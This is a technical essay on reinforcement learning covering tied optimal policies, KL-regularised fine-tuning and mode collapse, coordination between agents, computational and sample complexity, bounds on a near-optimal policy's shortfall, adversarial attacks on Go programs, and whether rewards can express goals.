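Suppose an agent can go left or right, and both are optimal. Going left leaves it one optimal action at each later step, while going right leaves it two. Choosing evenly between two actions has an entropy of log 2, so with γ = 0.9, going right adds (0.9 + 0.81 + …) log 2 = 9 log 2 of discounted entropy. In the limit, the odds that the agent goes right are 2⁹, or 512, to 1. Jhaveri and colleagues found a similar effect in a numerical example with three states, where the learned policy settled on one of two optimal actions.

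They also propose using two temperatures to get an even choice in each state. The agent calculates its action values at a temperature σ and converts them to probabilities at a higher temperature τ. The entropy bonus changes the values by an amount proportional to σ, and the conversion divides that amount by τ. If σ/τ tends to zero, for instance because σ = τ², the effect of future entropy disappears, and the agent at the crossroads goes left and right equally often.

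With a continuous range of actions, the regularised policy may never pick the optimal action. In another of their examples, the agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 only if it picks exactly ½. A policy that spreads its probability smoothly over the range has zero probability of picking exactly ½, so its expected reward is zero at every temperature.

### Staying close to a reference policy

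The designer can favour policies close to a reference policy instead of more random ones. Developers often do this with language models. They train a model on a large amount of text, then use reinforcement learning to improve its answers. During this second stage, they penalise the model for moving too far from the original so that it continues to write fluently.

The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Treat each complete answer y as one action, with probability π(y) under the new policy and ρ(y) under the reference policy. The divergence is

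KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) log[ π(y)/ρ(y) ].

It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are the same. If R(y) is the reward for answer y and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty, the objective is

Σ π(y)R(y) − β KL(π‖ρ).

To find the optimum, define a new distribution G(y) = ρ(y)e^(R(y)/β)/Z, where Z is the sum of ρ(y)e^(R(y)/β) over all answers. Then R(y) = β log[ Z G(y)/ρ(y) ]. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms with log ρ(y) cancel, leaving

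β log Z − β KL(π‖G).

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π = G. The only optimal policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(R(y)/β). If the reference policy gives all answers the same probability, this reduces to the entropy formula.

Suppose a model has two correct answers with reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong one with 0.1. Correct answers have a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the new probabilities are about 0.640, 0.320 and 0.039. With β = 0.1, they are almost exactly ⅔, ⅓ and 0. Weakening the penalty makes the wrong answer less likely, but the first correct answer remains twice as likely as the second for any β, because they have the same reward and their probabilities are therefore multiplied by the same factor.

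If the rewards differ slightly, a weak penalty can leave the worse answer with almost no probability. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two answers that have the same reference probability and rewards that differ by 0.1. When the penalty's weight, β, is 0.001, a commonly used value, the better answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³.

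"Mode collapse" means that a policy concentrates on one or a few of many good answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL regularisation prevents it, since every answer with a positive reference probability keeps a positive probability. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from the same formula that it does not. Both are right about the mathematics, but a positive probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and the policy will then almost never produce the answer.

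### When the training method chooses

The starting policy can act as a reference even when the objective doesn't include a reference policy. A policy gradient method repeatedly adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. The natural policy gradient measures the size of an adjustment by how much it changes the action probabilities. Müller and Cayci study an idealised version with exact gradients and continuous training, in a finite MDP where every policy that gives all actions a positive probability visits every state.

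They prove that training for time t produces exactly the policy that a KL penalty of strength 1/t would select, with the starting policy as the reference. As t grows, the policy approaches the optimal policy closest to the starting one. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence in each state, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits that state. For example, if the first two of three answers are equally good and the third is worse, a model that starts with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 approaches ⅔, ⅓ and 0.

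The ordinary policy gradient can behave differently. Suppose a softmax policy has a separate preference for each answer. According to Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the probabilities of answers i and j then change according to

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where aᵢ is the reward for answer i minus the current average reward. The probabilities on the right-hand side favour answers that are already common. In our example, both correct answers have a reward of 1 and the average reward is 1 − p₃, where p₃ is the probability of the wrong answer. So a₁ = a₂ = p₃, and the equation becomes d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)p₃. The first answer pulls further ahead of the second for as long as the model still makes mistakes.

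Solving the equations for this example gives the following ratios:

| Probability of the wrong answer | Ratio of the two correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 to 1 |
| 0.8% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 0.03% | 18 to 1 |

The ratio grows without limit, so in theory the second answer disappears. Sinha and colleagues describe this growth as exponential and collapse as inevitable. In the example, though, the ratio grows only about as fast as the square root of training time, because p₃ shrinks. If every answer were correct, the exact gradient would be zero and the probabilities wouldn't change.

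They also blame the expected-return objective itself for the collapse, but the collapse comes from combining that objective with a particular way of adjusting the policy. Expected return is the same however the policy divides probability between the correct answers, and the natural policy gradient maximises it without changing the ratio of those probabilities. Their equation also doesn't support their claim that KL regularisation makes no difference, because they derive it without a KL term. With that term, the optimum keeps the 2:1 ratio.

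### Experiments on lost diversity

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* argued that maximising reward alone is the wrong objective for language models because it leads to collapse. More recent experiments measure this collapse and test ways to prevent it.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several penalty strengths and random seeds. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. Under the formula for the optimum, the model should have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the learning process probably contributed to the collapse.

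Their remedy raises the reward of good answers that are rare under the reference policy. An answer half as likely as the most common good answer gets an extra reward of β log 2, which makes the two equally likely at the optimum. Many runs with this change produced 1 and 2 almost equally often and still learned the right format.

The benefit was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on conversations, with a separate model supplying the rewards, then counted how many distinct kinds of answer each version gave. The original model averaged 4.01. Two standard training methods lowered the average to 3.96 and 3.88, but both drops were smaller than the measurement error of about 0.25. Two versions of the remedy reached 4.14 and 4.62. On another measure, based on the answers' meaning, the remedy did no better than standard training, and all the trained models were less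 diverse than the original.

Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by an estimate of how often the model currently gives that answer. They apply this to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They test it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, such as finding all the causal diagrams that fit some data. The figures are the share of valid solutions each trained model found. FlowRL is another method intended to preserve diversity.

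| Method | Causal diagrams | 3D structures | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| GRPO with scaled rewards | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large but depend on the settings. On the causal diagrams, the scaled method found only 17.6% when it sampled four answers at a time, hardly more than GRPO. With so few samples, it can't accurately estimate how common each answer is.

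In a simpler test, an agent crossed a grid to one of two destinations with equal rewards. Thirty-five paths led to A and seven led to B. The agent trained with GRPO found both early in training but ended up choosing A nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. The bonus favours A because it encourages variety among paths rather than destinations. If the bonus counts every step equally, the ideal regularised policy takes all 42 paths equally often and so reaches A five times as often as B. The trained agent favoured A much more strongly than that. The version with scaled rewards kept visiting both destinations about equally.

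Scaling the rewards lowers the expected return when they are unequal, because it makes the probability of each outcome proportional to its reward. A courier trained this way would take the road and the ferry 34.5% of the time each and walk the other 31%. Its expected return would be about 9.69, so its policy would no longer be optimal.

Both groups also tested their methods on designing drug molecules, with the established program REINVENT as the baseline. On one task, Sinha and colleagues report that REINVENT found about one molecule above a quality threshold of 0.80, while their method found 1,478. But in the experiments of GX-Chen and colleagues, REINVENT found 5,433 molecules on a task with the same name and threshold, and their remedy raised this only to 5,635. The limit of 5,000 evaluations that Sinha and colleagues set doesn't explain the difference, because REINVENT needed only about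 1,400 to find its first hundred molecules in the other study. Their baseline may have been poorly set up for this task.

### Two agents with different optimal policies

Ties cause another problem when agents have to work together. Suppose two couriers must take the same route to hand over a parcel. They earn the usual reward for that route if they do, and nothing otherwise. There are two optimal joint policies, each with a value of 10: both couriers take the road, or both take the ferry. But if the couriers come from separate training runs, one may have learned to take the road and the other the ferry. They then earn nothing, even though each follows its part of an optimal joint policy.

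A single agent can safely combine an optimal action in one state with an optimal action in another. The couriers, however, make their two choices in the same state, and those choices are optimal only as a pair. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem unless they share the same coin toss. If each independently chooses between road and ferry with equal probability, they match half the time and their expected return is 5. They can do better if they see and remember which route the other took. If each tosses a coin until they match and they then stick to that route, their expected return is 5/0.55, or about 9.1.

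Hu, Lerer, Peysakhovich and Foerster studied this problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). In their simplest example, two players who have never met each choose one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train with copies of themselves learn to agree on one of the nine. When paired with an agent from another training run, they match only about one time in nine, so their average reward is about 0.11. The tenth lever is the better choice because it is the only one that a stranger can tell apart from the others.

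Other-play trains each agent with a partner whose actions are randomly relabelled in ways that leave the game unchanged. An agent can no longer rely on an arbitrary agreement about which of the nine interchangeable levers to pull, so it learns to pull the tenth. Other-play also improved cooperation between separately trained agents in the card game Hanabi.

Couriers that can't tell the road from the ferry should walk for the same reason. They earn 9 if both walk and 5 if they guess. The optimal policy for a pair that has trained together is therefore a poor choice for a pair that hasn't.

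Other-play can itself have several optimal policies that fail when combined. Treutlein, Dennis, Oesterheld and Foerster (2021) showed this in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* and added a rule for choosing among those policies. The couriers could also use a rule, such as choosing the tied route with the lower variance. They would then both take the road and earn 10, but only if both designers had adopted that rule.

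## Finding a near-optimal policy and bounding its shortfall

Finding an optimal policy is rarely possible outside small examples. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, list three conditions for solving the Bellman optimality equation exactly. The agent must know the environment's probabilities and rewards accurately and have enough computing power, and the states must have the Markov property.

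Backgammon meets the first and third conditions, because the rules fix the probabilities and the board shows everything that matters. But the game has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving the equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers. At a billion states per second, one sweep of value iteration would take about 3,000 years. The largest supercomputers now perform more than 10¹⁸ operations per second, so computing time is less of an obstacle, but storing one byte per state would still take 100 million terabytes.

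An agent in such a task has to settle for a near-optimal policy. It would help to know how far that policy can fall short of the optimum, even though the optimum is unknown.

### How hard the exact problem is

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classifies how hard it is to compute an optimal policy. If the agent can observe the state, methods such as linear programming solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows at most like a fixed power of the size of the tables of rewards and transition probabilities. These methods are impractical for backgammon because its tables are so large.

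They also proved that the problem is P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Dividing the work among many processors therefore probably can't speed it up dramatically. But if every action has only one possible outcome, the problem can be solved very quickly in parallel.

When the agent only partly observes the state, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest in this class, are probably harder than NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. According to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, even an agent with unlimited time to calculate before starting would probably need more than polynomial time or memory to act optimally once it had started. If the agent observes nothing, the problem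 is only NP-complete.

They left open how hard partially observable problems are when there is no time limit. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can always determine whether such a problem has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. Their proof adapts a result about machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols. No algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. An agent that observes nothing can only follow a list of actions, which corresponds to the string.

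The result covers discounted returns, but an algorithm can still approximate the best discounted value as closely as one likes. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 0.1, so the best value is at most 0.1 above the value of the best 44-step plan. Longer plans narrow this range. Eventually the range excludes the threshold, showing which side of the threshold the best value is on, unless the two are equal, in which case the search never ends.

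Checking every policy is infeasible. With two actions and two possible observations, a ten-step policy must choose an action in 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, deterministic policies. Practical methods search more selectively. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) mentions one called heuristic search value iteration, which maintains a lower and an upper bound on the best value. With discounting, the bounds eventually get as close together as one likes.

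Without discounting, even approximation can be impossible. If an agent has unlimited time to reach a target, no algorithm can always distinguish problems where the agent's best chance of success is above ⅔ from problems where it is below ⅓. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*.

Fijalkow and colleagues identify a large class of problems that avoid this difficulty. In a posterior-deterministic problem, the current state, the action and the next observation together determine the next state, so once an agent knows its state, it can always keep track of it. The courier that can't tell whether it works from North or South faces such a problem, because every trip ends at the depot where it began. For this class, their algorithm can approximate the highest possible probability of reaching a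 target to any desired accuracy.

Restricting the agent to stationary policies, which ignore past observations, doesn't make the problem easy either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that an efficient algorithm can approximate the value of the best stationary policy only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

### From errors in values to lost return

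When the agent can observe the state but has too many states for an exact solution, it usually estimates the values and follows the greedy policy for its estimates. Suppose the estimate v̂ differs from v* by at most ε in every state. The agent chooses between actions by comparing

r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) v̂(s′).

If the rewards and probabilities are correct, this expression is wrong by at most γε, because the error comes only from the next state's value. At worst, the agent overrates the action it takes by γε and underrates the best action by the same amount. The true values of these two actions therefore differ by at most 2γε.

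A policy's shortfall is the expected discounted sum of the gaps of its actions. If no gap exceeds 2γε, the sum is at most 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + …), so

v*(s) − vπ(s) ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

The loss can be up to 18 times the error in the values when γ = 0.9, and up to 198 times when γ = 0.99.

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightened a bound that Dimitri Bertsekas published in 1987. They saw the bound as a partial justification for function approximation, because it guarantees that small errors in the values cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance. They also extended it to Q-learning, which estimates action values directly. If the estimated action values are off by at most ε, the action with the highest estimate can be up to 2ε worse than the best action. The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 20 times the error when γ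 = 0.9.

The course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* state the same theorem and suggest that the bound is probably loose. It often is, but in the courier example the robot can lose exactly this much. Suppose its estimates are each off by 2/9, too low for the depot (about 9.78) and too high for the outpost (about 9.22). Returning from the outpost then appears to be worth 0.9 × 9.78 = 8.8, and staying appears to be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 9.22 = 8.8. If the robot breaks this tie by staying, it will stay forever and lose 4, which equals the bound of 18 × 2/9.

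If both errors are below 2/9, the robot loses nothing, because returning still looks better. At the depot, errors in the values cannot affect its choice, because all three actions lead back there. In any finite MDP, the greedy policy is exactly optimal once 2γε is smaller than the smallest positive gap.

### Measuring the shortfall without knowing the optimum

To use this bound, one needs to know ε, and it's hard to know how far an estimate is from v* without knowing v*. But one can apply another sweep of value iteration and see how much the estimates change. Let m be the smallest change in any state and M the largest, counting decreases as negative. If π is greedy for the estimates v before the sweep, then

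v(s) + m/(1 − γ) ≤ vπ(s) ≤ v*(s) ≤ v(s) + M/(1 − γ).

The upper bound holds because the changes shrink from sweep to sweep, which is also why the sweeps converge to v*. If one sweep raises no entry by more than M, that sweep and all later ones together raise no entry by more than M/(1 − γ). The lower bound follows in the same way from repeated sweeps with the fixed policy π, which converge to vπ. The shortfall of π is therefore at most (M − m)/(1 − γ).

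The next table shows this for the courier, with values starting at zero. The policy in each row is greedy with respect to the estimates before that sweep.

| Sweep | Change at depot | Change at outpost | Bound on shortfall | Largest actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |

On the fourth sweep, both entries rise by 0.729, from 2.71 and 1.71. Because the two rises are equal, the lower and upper bounds coincide. Adding 0.729/0.1 = 7.29 to the values before the sweep gives 10 at the depot and 9 at the outpost. Four sweeps are enough to prove that the policy is optimal, even though the estimates used to choose it are still 7.29 too low.

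This check requires knowing the rewards and transition probabilities and sweeping through every state. Backgammon has too many states for such a sweep, and an agent that has to learn the environment's rules doesn't know the transition probabilities.

### How much experience a learner needs

A learner cannot be certain of finding a near-optimal policy, because an unlucky series of ferry crossings could mislead it for any length of time. A learning method is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a policy within ε of the optimum. Its sample complexity is the amount of data it needs to do so.

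The simplest setting has a simulator that the learner can start in any state. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best methods need about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

simulated steps. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that no method can do substantially better on every problem, and that this number is sufficient when ε is small. Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, extended the result to larger values of ε.

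The factor SA is there because the learner has to try every action in every state, and the ε² is there because halving a statistical error takes four times as much data. The power of 1/(1 − γ) is three because the variances of the separate steps have to add up to the variance of the whole return, so the return can't vary by its full range of about 1/(1 − γ) on every step. If it could, errors building up over about 1/(1 − γ) steps would give a total error of about 1/(1 − γ)² divided by the square root of the number of trials per action, and the required number of trials would be proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴.

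With the courier's five state-action pairs, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 500,000 steps. For γ = 0.99 it gives 500 million. Part of this increase comes from keeping ε fixed while the largest possible return grows from 10 to 100. If ε also grows tenfold, to 1, the formula gives 5 million. These are worst-case figures, and the courier's simple rules would take far less data to learn.

A simulator lets the learner practise in states it might otherwise never reach. A real courier that starts at the depot never sees the outpost, so at most it can learn a policy that is near-optimal from the depot.

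Boone and Tuynman note that bounds for average reward depend on the bias of the optimal policy, rather than on a horizon set by a discount factor. A learner has no reliable way to estimate this bias beforehand.

Regret is the difference between the total expected reward of an optimal policy and that of the learner over the whole learning period. Unlike PAC learning, it counts the rewards that the learner gives up while exploring. In the drug trial from Jamieson's notes, a PAC guarantee would concern only the final recommendation, while regret would include the harm to patients who received the worse drug during the trial.

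Suppose the task has K episodes of H steps each, and the probabilities may depend on the step. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a method whose regret is at most about √(H³SAK), again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee substantially less. For H = 10, S = 2 and A = 3, the formula gives an average loss per episode of about 0.77 over 10,000 episodes and 0.077 over a million.

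This kind of guarantee assumes that each episode gives the agent a fresh start. In a single endless run, one exploratory action might break a robot or put it in a state it can't leave. If the learner can't tell in advance which action is dangerous, it may lose reward on every later step, so its regret grows in proportion to time.

### What a small shortfall can hide

All these guarantees describe a policy's shortfall with a single number, or one number for each starting state. The performance difference formula shows how losses in different states contribute to it. For any two policies π and μ,

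vμ(s) − vπ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( qπ(sₜ, aₜ) − vπ(sₜ) ) ],

where the agent starts in s and follows μ. The term in round brackets, called the advantage, is what the agent gains by taking action aₜ once and then following π, compared with following π straight away.

The formula follows from replacing qπ(sₜ, aₜ) with the expected value of rₜ + γvπ(sₜ₊₁). The discounted rewards add up to vμ(s). The other terms cancel in pairs, as they did for the sum of gaps, leaving −vπ(s).

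For example, suppose π always walks from the depot and μ always takes the road. Taking the road once and then walking is worth 9.1, an advantage of 0.1 over always walking. A courier that follows μ gains this advantage on every trip, and 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is the known difference between the two policies. If π is optimal, every advantage is zero or negative, and the formula becomes the sum of gaps used to derive the greedy policy's bound.

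The formula weights each advantage by how often μ visits the state. A learner whose data come from π may have little information about the losses in states that μ visits often but π rarely visits.

The weighting also means that a very bad decision in a rare state hardly affects the return. Suppose a bridge is out in one ten-thousandth of a courier robot's discounted state visits, and its policy is to drive on. Driving on destroys the robot, a loss of 10. The discounted visits to all states add up to 10, so the visits to this state add up to 0.001, and the policy's return is lower by 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. Walking on the first trip, when the road was open, would lower the return by 0.1. By expected return, a courier that takes one slow walk is therefore worse than one that drives on whenever the bridge is out.

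If the loss of 10 measures everything that matters about the accident, this ranking is correct, because the accident is so unlikely. But someone who sees only a shortfall of 0.01 can't tell whether it comes from many small mistakes or one rare disaster. The shortfall also depends on how often the bridge is out. If that becomes a hundred times as common, the same policy will have a shortfall of about 1.

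Requiring the policy to be near-optimal from every state would rule this courier out, because its shortfall is 10 if it starts at the broken bridge. The greedy policy's bound is useful because it covers every state. But it also requires accurate value estimates in every state, including rare ones, where a learner has the least data.

A near-optimal policy's shortfall can also become much larger over time, whereas a policy that is exactly optimal from the start remains optimal for as long as the agent follows it. If a courier takes the road 22 times and then always walks, its shortfall at the start is 0.9²² × 1, or about 0.098, so its policy is 0.1-optimal at that point. After the 22 trips, its shortfall is 1. In general, if an event happens after t steps with probability p, the agent can lose up to ε/(pγᵗ) when it happens and still be ε-optimal at the start. Excluding such losses requires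 the policy to be within ε of the optimum after every possible history.

A guarantee that covers only a fixed number of steps is weaker still. *Notions of Optimality* calls a policy (ε, T)-optimal if it is within ε of the optimum for the next T steps. A courier that always stays at the outpost is (0, 2)-optimal, because staying is the best plan when only two steps count, but over an unlimited time it falls 4 short of the optimum.

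### Strong programs with weak spots

Rare states also make good approximation possible. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned to play exceptionally well by playing against itself. According to Sutton and Barto, it might still make bad decisions in a large fraction of all backgammon positions. These positions don't come up in games between experts, so the errors do little harm to its results. A method that learns from its own experience spends most of its effort on the states it visits often, whereas a sweep of value iteration treats all states alike.

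That works as long as the agent keeps meeting the same kinds of states, but an opponent may try to steer it into different ones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings where it plays better than any human.

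The attackers' most effective strategy was to let KataGo surround a group of their stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring, and then to surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late to save it, so the attackers could win without playing Go well in the ordinary sense. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

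In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on positions from such attacks, alternating for many rounds between training a new attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences worked against the earlier attacks, but newly trained attackers still won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the successful attacks again involved rings of stones.

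The results are consistent with KataGo's high win rate against ordinary opponents. For each player, the opponent is part of the environment, so a new opponent changes the transition probabilities. KataGo had learned mainly from games against itself, in which these positions were rare. A mistake with a tiny weight in those games had a weight close to 1 against an opponent that steered towards it. Training on known attacks makes the positions they use more common, but the next attacker can look for others.

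The weakness would have been hard to find by testing on randomly chosen games. If a fatal mistake occurs in one game out of 100,000, a tester who plays 1,000 games has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. A search for the policy's worst states can find such a mistake much sooner, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the policy has no such states.

### Certifying that a policy is optimal

Someone who knows the MDP can certify a policy with the bounds from value iteration. A learner has only data, and a tie between policies can then make it impossible to certify an optimal one. The example from Boone and Tuynman in which one policy earns 2 per step in the long run and another earns 2 + θ shows why. The learner knows everything except θ, a number close to zero. Call the two policies A and B. Their average rewards on successive steps are:

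| Starting state | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 2, 2, … | 0, 2 + θ, 2 + θ, … |
| Second | 3, 2, 2, … | 2 + θ, 2 + θ, 2 + θ, … |

A is better if θ is negative or zero. At zero, its bias is higher by 2 from the first state and by 1 from the second. B is better for every positive θ, however small, but it may take many steps to catch up. With θ = 0.001, B needs 2,000 steps to make up its initial loss of 2 when it starts in the first state.

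Each observed reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that when θ = 0, a learner usually stops within a million observations and declares that A is best. If θ is instead 0.00001, it adds only 10 to the total reward over a million observations, while the noise typically changes the total by about 1,000. The data look almost the same as when θ = 0, so the learner will usually stop and declare that A is best, which is now wrong. A learner that must keep its error probability below 5% for every θ therefore can't be sure of ever stopping when θ = 0.

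It can still make a good guess using the shrinking margin for ties in Boone and Tuynman's algorithm. The margin is t^(−1/4) after t steps, while sampling errors shrink faster, roughly in proportion to t^(−1/2). After 10,000 steps, the margin is 0.1 and a typical error is on the order of 0.01. A true tie will therefore usually stay within the margin, while a real difference will eventually exceed it.

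The example illustrates their theorem that, when the agent can get from any state to any other, a learner can know when to stop only if exactly one policy satisfies the optimality equations for both gain and bias. They call any policy that satisfies both Bellman-optimal. Conversely, if only one policy is Bellman-optimal, a learner can certify it in finite time, with any required error probability above zero. The same condition applies whether the learner is looking for a policy with the highest gain, the best bias or Blackwell optimality.

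If there are several Bellman-optimal policies, an arbitrarily small change to the MDP can make one of them the only policy with the highest gain, and another small change can do the same for a different one. So whatever the learner recommends, the recommendation is wrong for some MDP that fits the data almost equally well. If there is only one Bellman-optimal policy, it remains the only one under every sufficiently small change. Boone and Tuynman give a formula for how small the change must be, and their algorithm stops once its uncertainty about the MDP is smaller than that.

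If we remove the ferry from the courier example and add a route from the depot to the outpost with a reward of 0, the robot can travel both ways, and "road and return" is the only Bellman-optimal policy. According to the formula, it remains so as long as no average reward or transition probability changes by more than about 0.0067. With an error probability of 5%, the algorithm would stop after roughly 4.6 million steps of random exploration, having tried each of the five actions about 930,000 times. This is very slow for such a small problem, but the rule has to allow for noisy rewards.

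If the ferry is available again, it ties with the road, and no algorithm is guaranteed to certify either route as optimal, even though both are. Near-optimality is easier to certify. After about 40,000 crossings, the learner can be fairly confident that the ferry's average reward is within 0.01 of the road's, and so that recommending either route loses at most 0.01 per trip on average. Boone and Tuynman likewise suggest near-optimal policies as a way around their impossibility result.

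## Checking whether expected return expresses the goal

A policy can maximise expected return and still not do what its designer wanted. The courier's designer has to turn a goal, such as prompt deliveries without accidents, into a table of rewards. For some goals, there may be no suitable table.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) implies that a suitable reward always exists. He proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward, a single number the agent receives at each step. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) argues that if he and Sutton are both right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build an intelligent machine.

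The hypothesis also has practical arguments in its favour. An agent that has to act must settle trade-offs, and it can do so by comparing options on a single number. Rewards that depend only on the latest state and action also make the Bellman equations possible, and most planning and learning methods rely on those equations. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among the field's dogmas but credit it with leading to many of the field's best-known results.

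Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by a goal.

### A goal as a single policy

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that the hypothesis is true when the goal is for the agent to follow one particular deterministic stationary policy. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the action that the policy takes in each state and −1 for every other action. This works for the same reason as the earlier reward of 0 and −1.

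Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, seem to contradict this. They describe a single policy that no reward can express, because it differs from another policy only in a state that the agent never reaches. The results disagree because they use different standards of optimality. Abel and colleagues compare values only from the starting state, and no reward can separate "road and return" from "road and stay" when the agent starts at the depot. If the goal is "road and return", the reward of 1 or −1 still makes it the only uniformly optimal policy.

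Random policies are an exception, because no Markov reward can make one the only optimal policy. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. If that policy is optimal, so is always playing rock.

A reward of this kind isn't much use, though, because the designer has to know the right action in every state beforehand. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour partly because it leaves the agent little to work out. The reward also treats all mistakes alike. Abel and colleagues describe a grid with a goal square and a fire. An agent that walks into the fire and one that never leaves the start both fail, but most designers would consider walking into the fire worse. How the reward ranks imperfect policies matters in practice because learners in complex environments rarely find an optimal policy, as Skalse and Abate say.

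### A goal as a set of acceptable policies

Suppose a courier shuttles between two towns, A and B, and can make each crossing by road or by ferry. Its owner wants it to go out by one route and come back by the other, in either order. Abel and colleagues study a task with this structure, in which there are two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Any combination of optimal actions in different states is itself an optimal policy, so any Markov reward that makes the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

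One might settle for a reward that puts both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones, even if only one of them is optimal. But that is impossible too. Every round trip collects one reward at A and one at B. Starting from A, a policy's value is therefore

v = [ r(A, route out) + γ r(B, route back) ] / (1 − γ²).

If we add up the values of the two acceptable policies, each of the four possible rewards appears once. The same is true for the two unacceptable policies, so

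v(road, ferry) + v(ferry, road) = v(road, road) + v(ferry, ferry).

If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right.

The weaker standard does help for other tasks. Suppose the owner objects only to taking the ferry both ways. No reward can make the other three policies equally good without making taking the ferry both ways just as good. But a reward of 0 for the road and −1 for the ferry makes all three better than it. With γ = 0.9, they are worth 0, −4.7 and −5.3, while taking the ferry both ways is worth −10.

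Abel and colleagues also tested how common inexpressible tasks are. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all of these environments, some sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. Inexpressible tasks therefore aren't confined to contrived examples, but these results don't establish how often people's goals are inexpressible, since nobody chooses acceptable policies at random.

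### A goal as a preference over histories

Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between histories, without mentioning policies or the environment. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and an action. The preference also covers lotteries, which give different histories with specified probabilities. Each policy produces a lottery over histories of a given length. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, its lottery is always at least as good as the other's.

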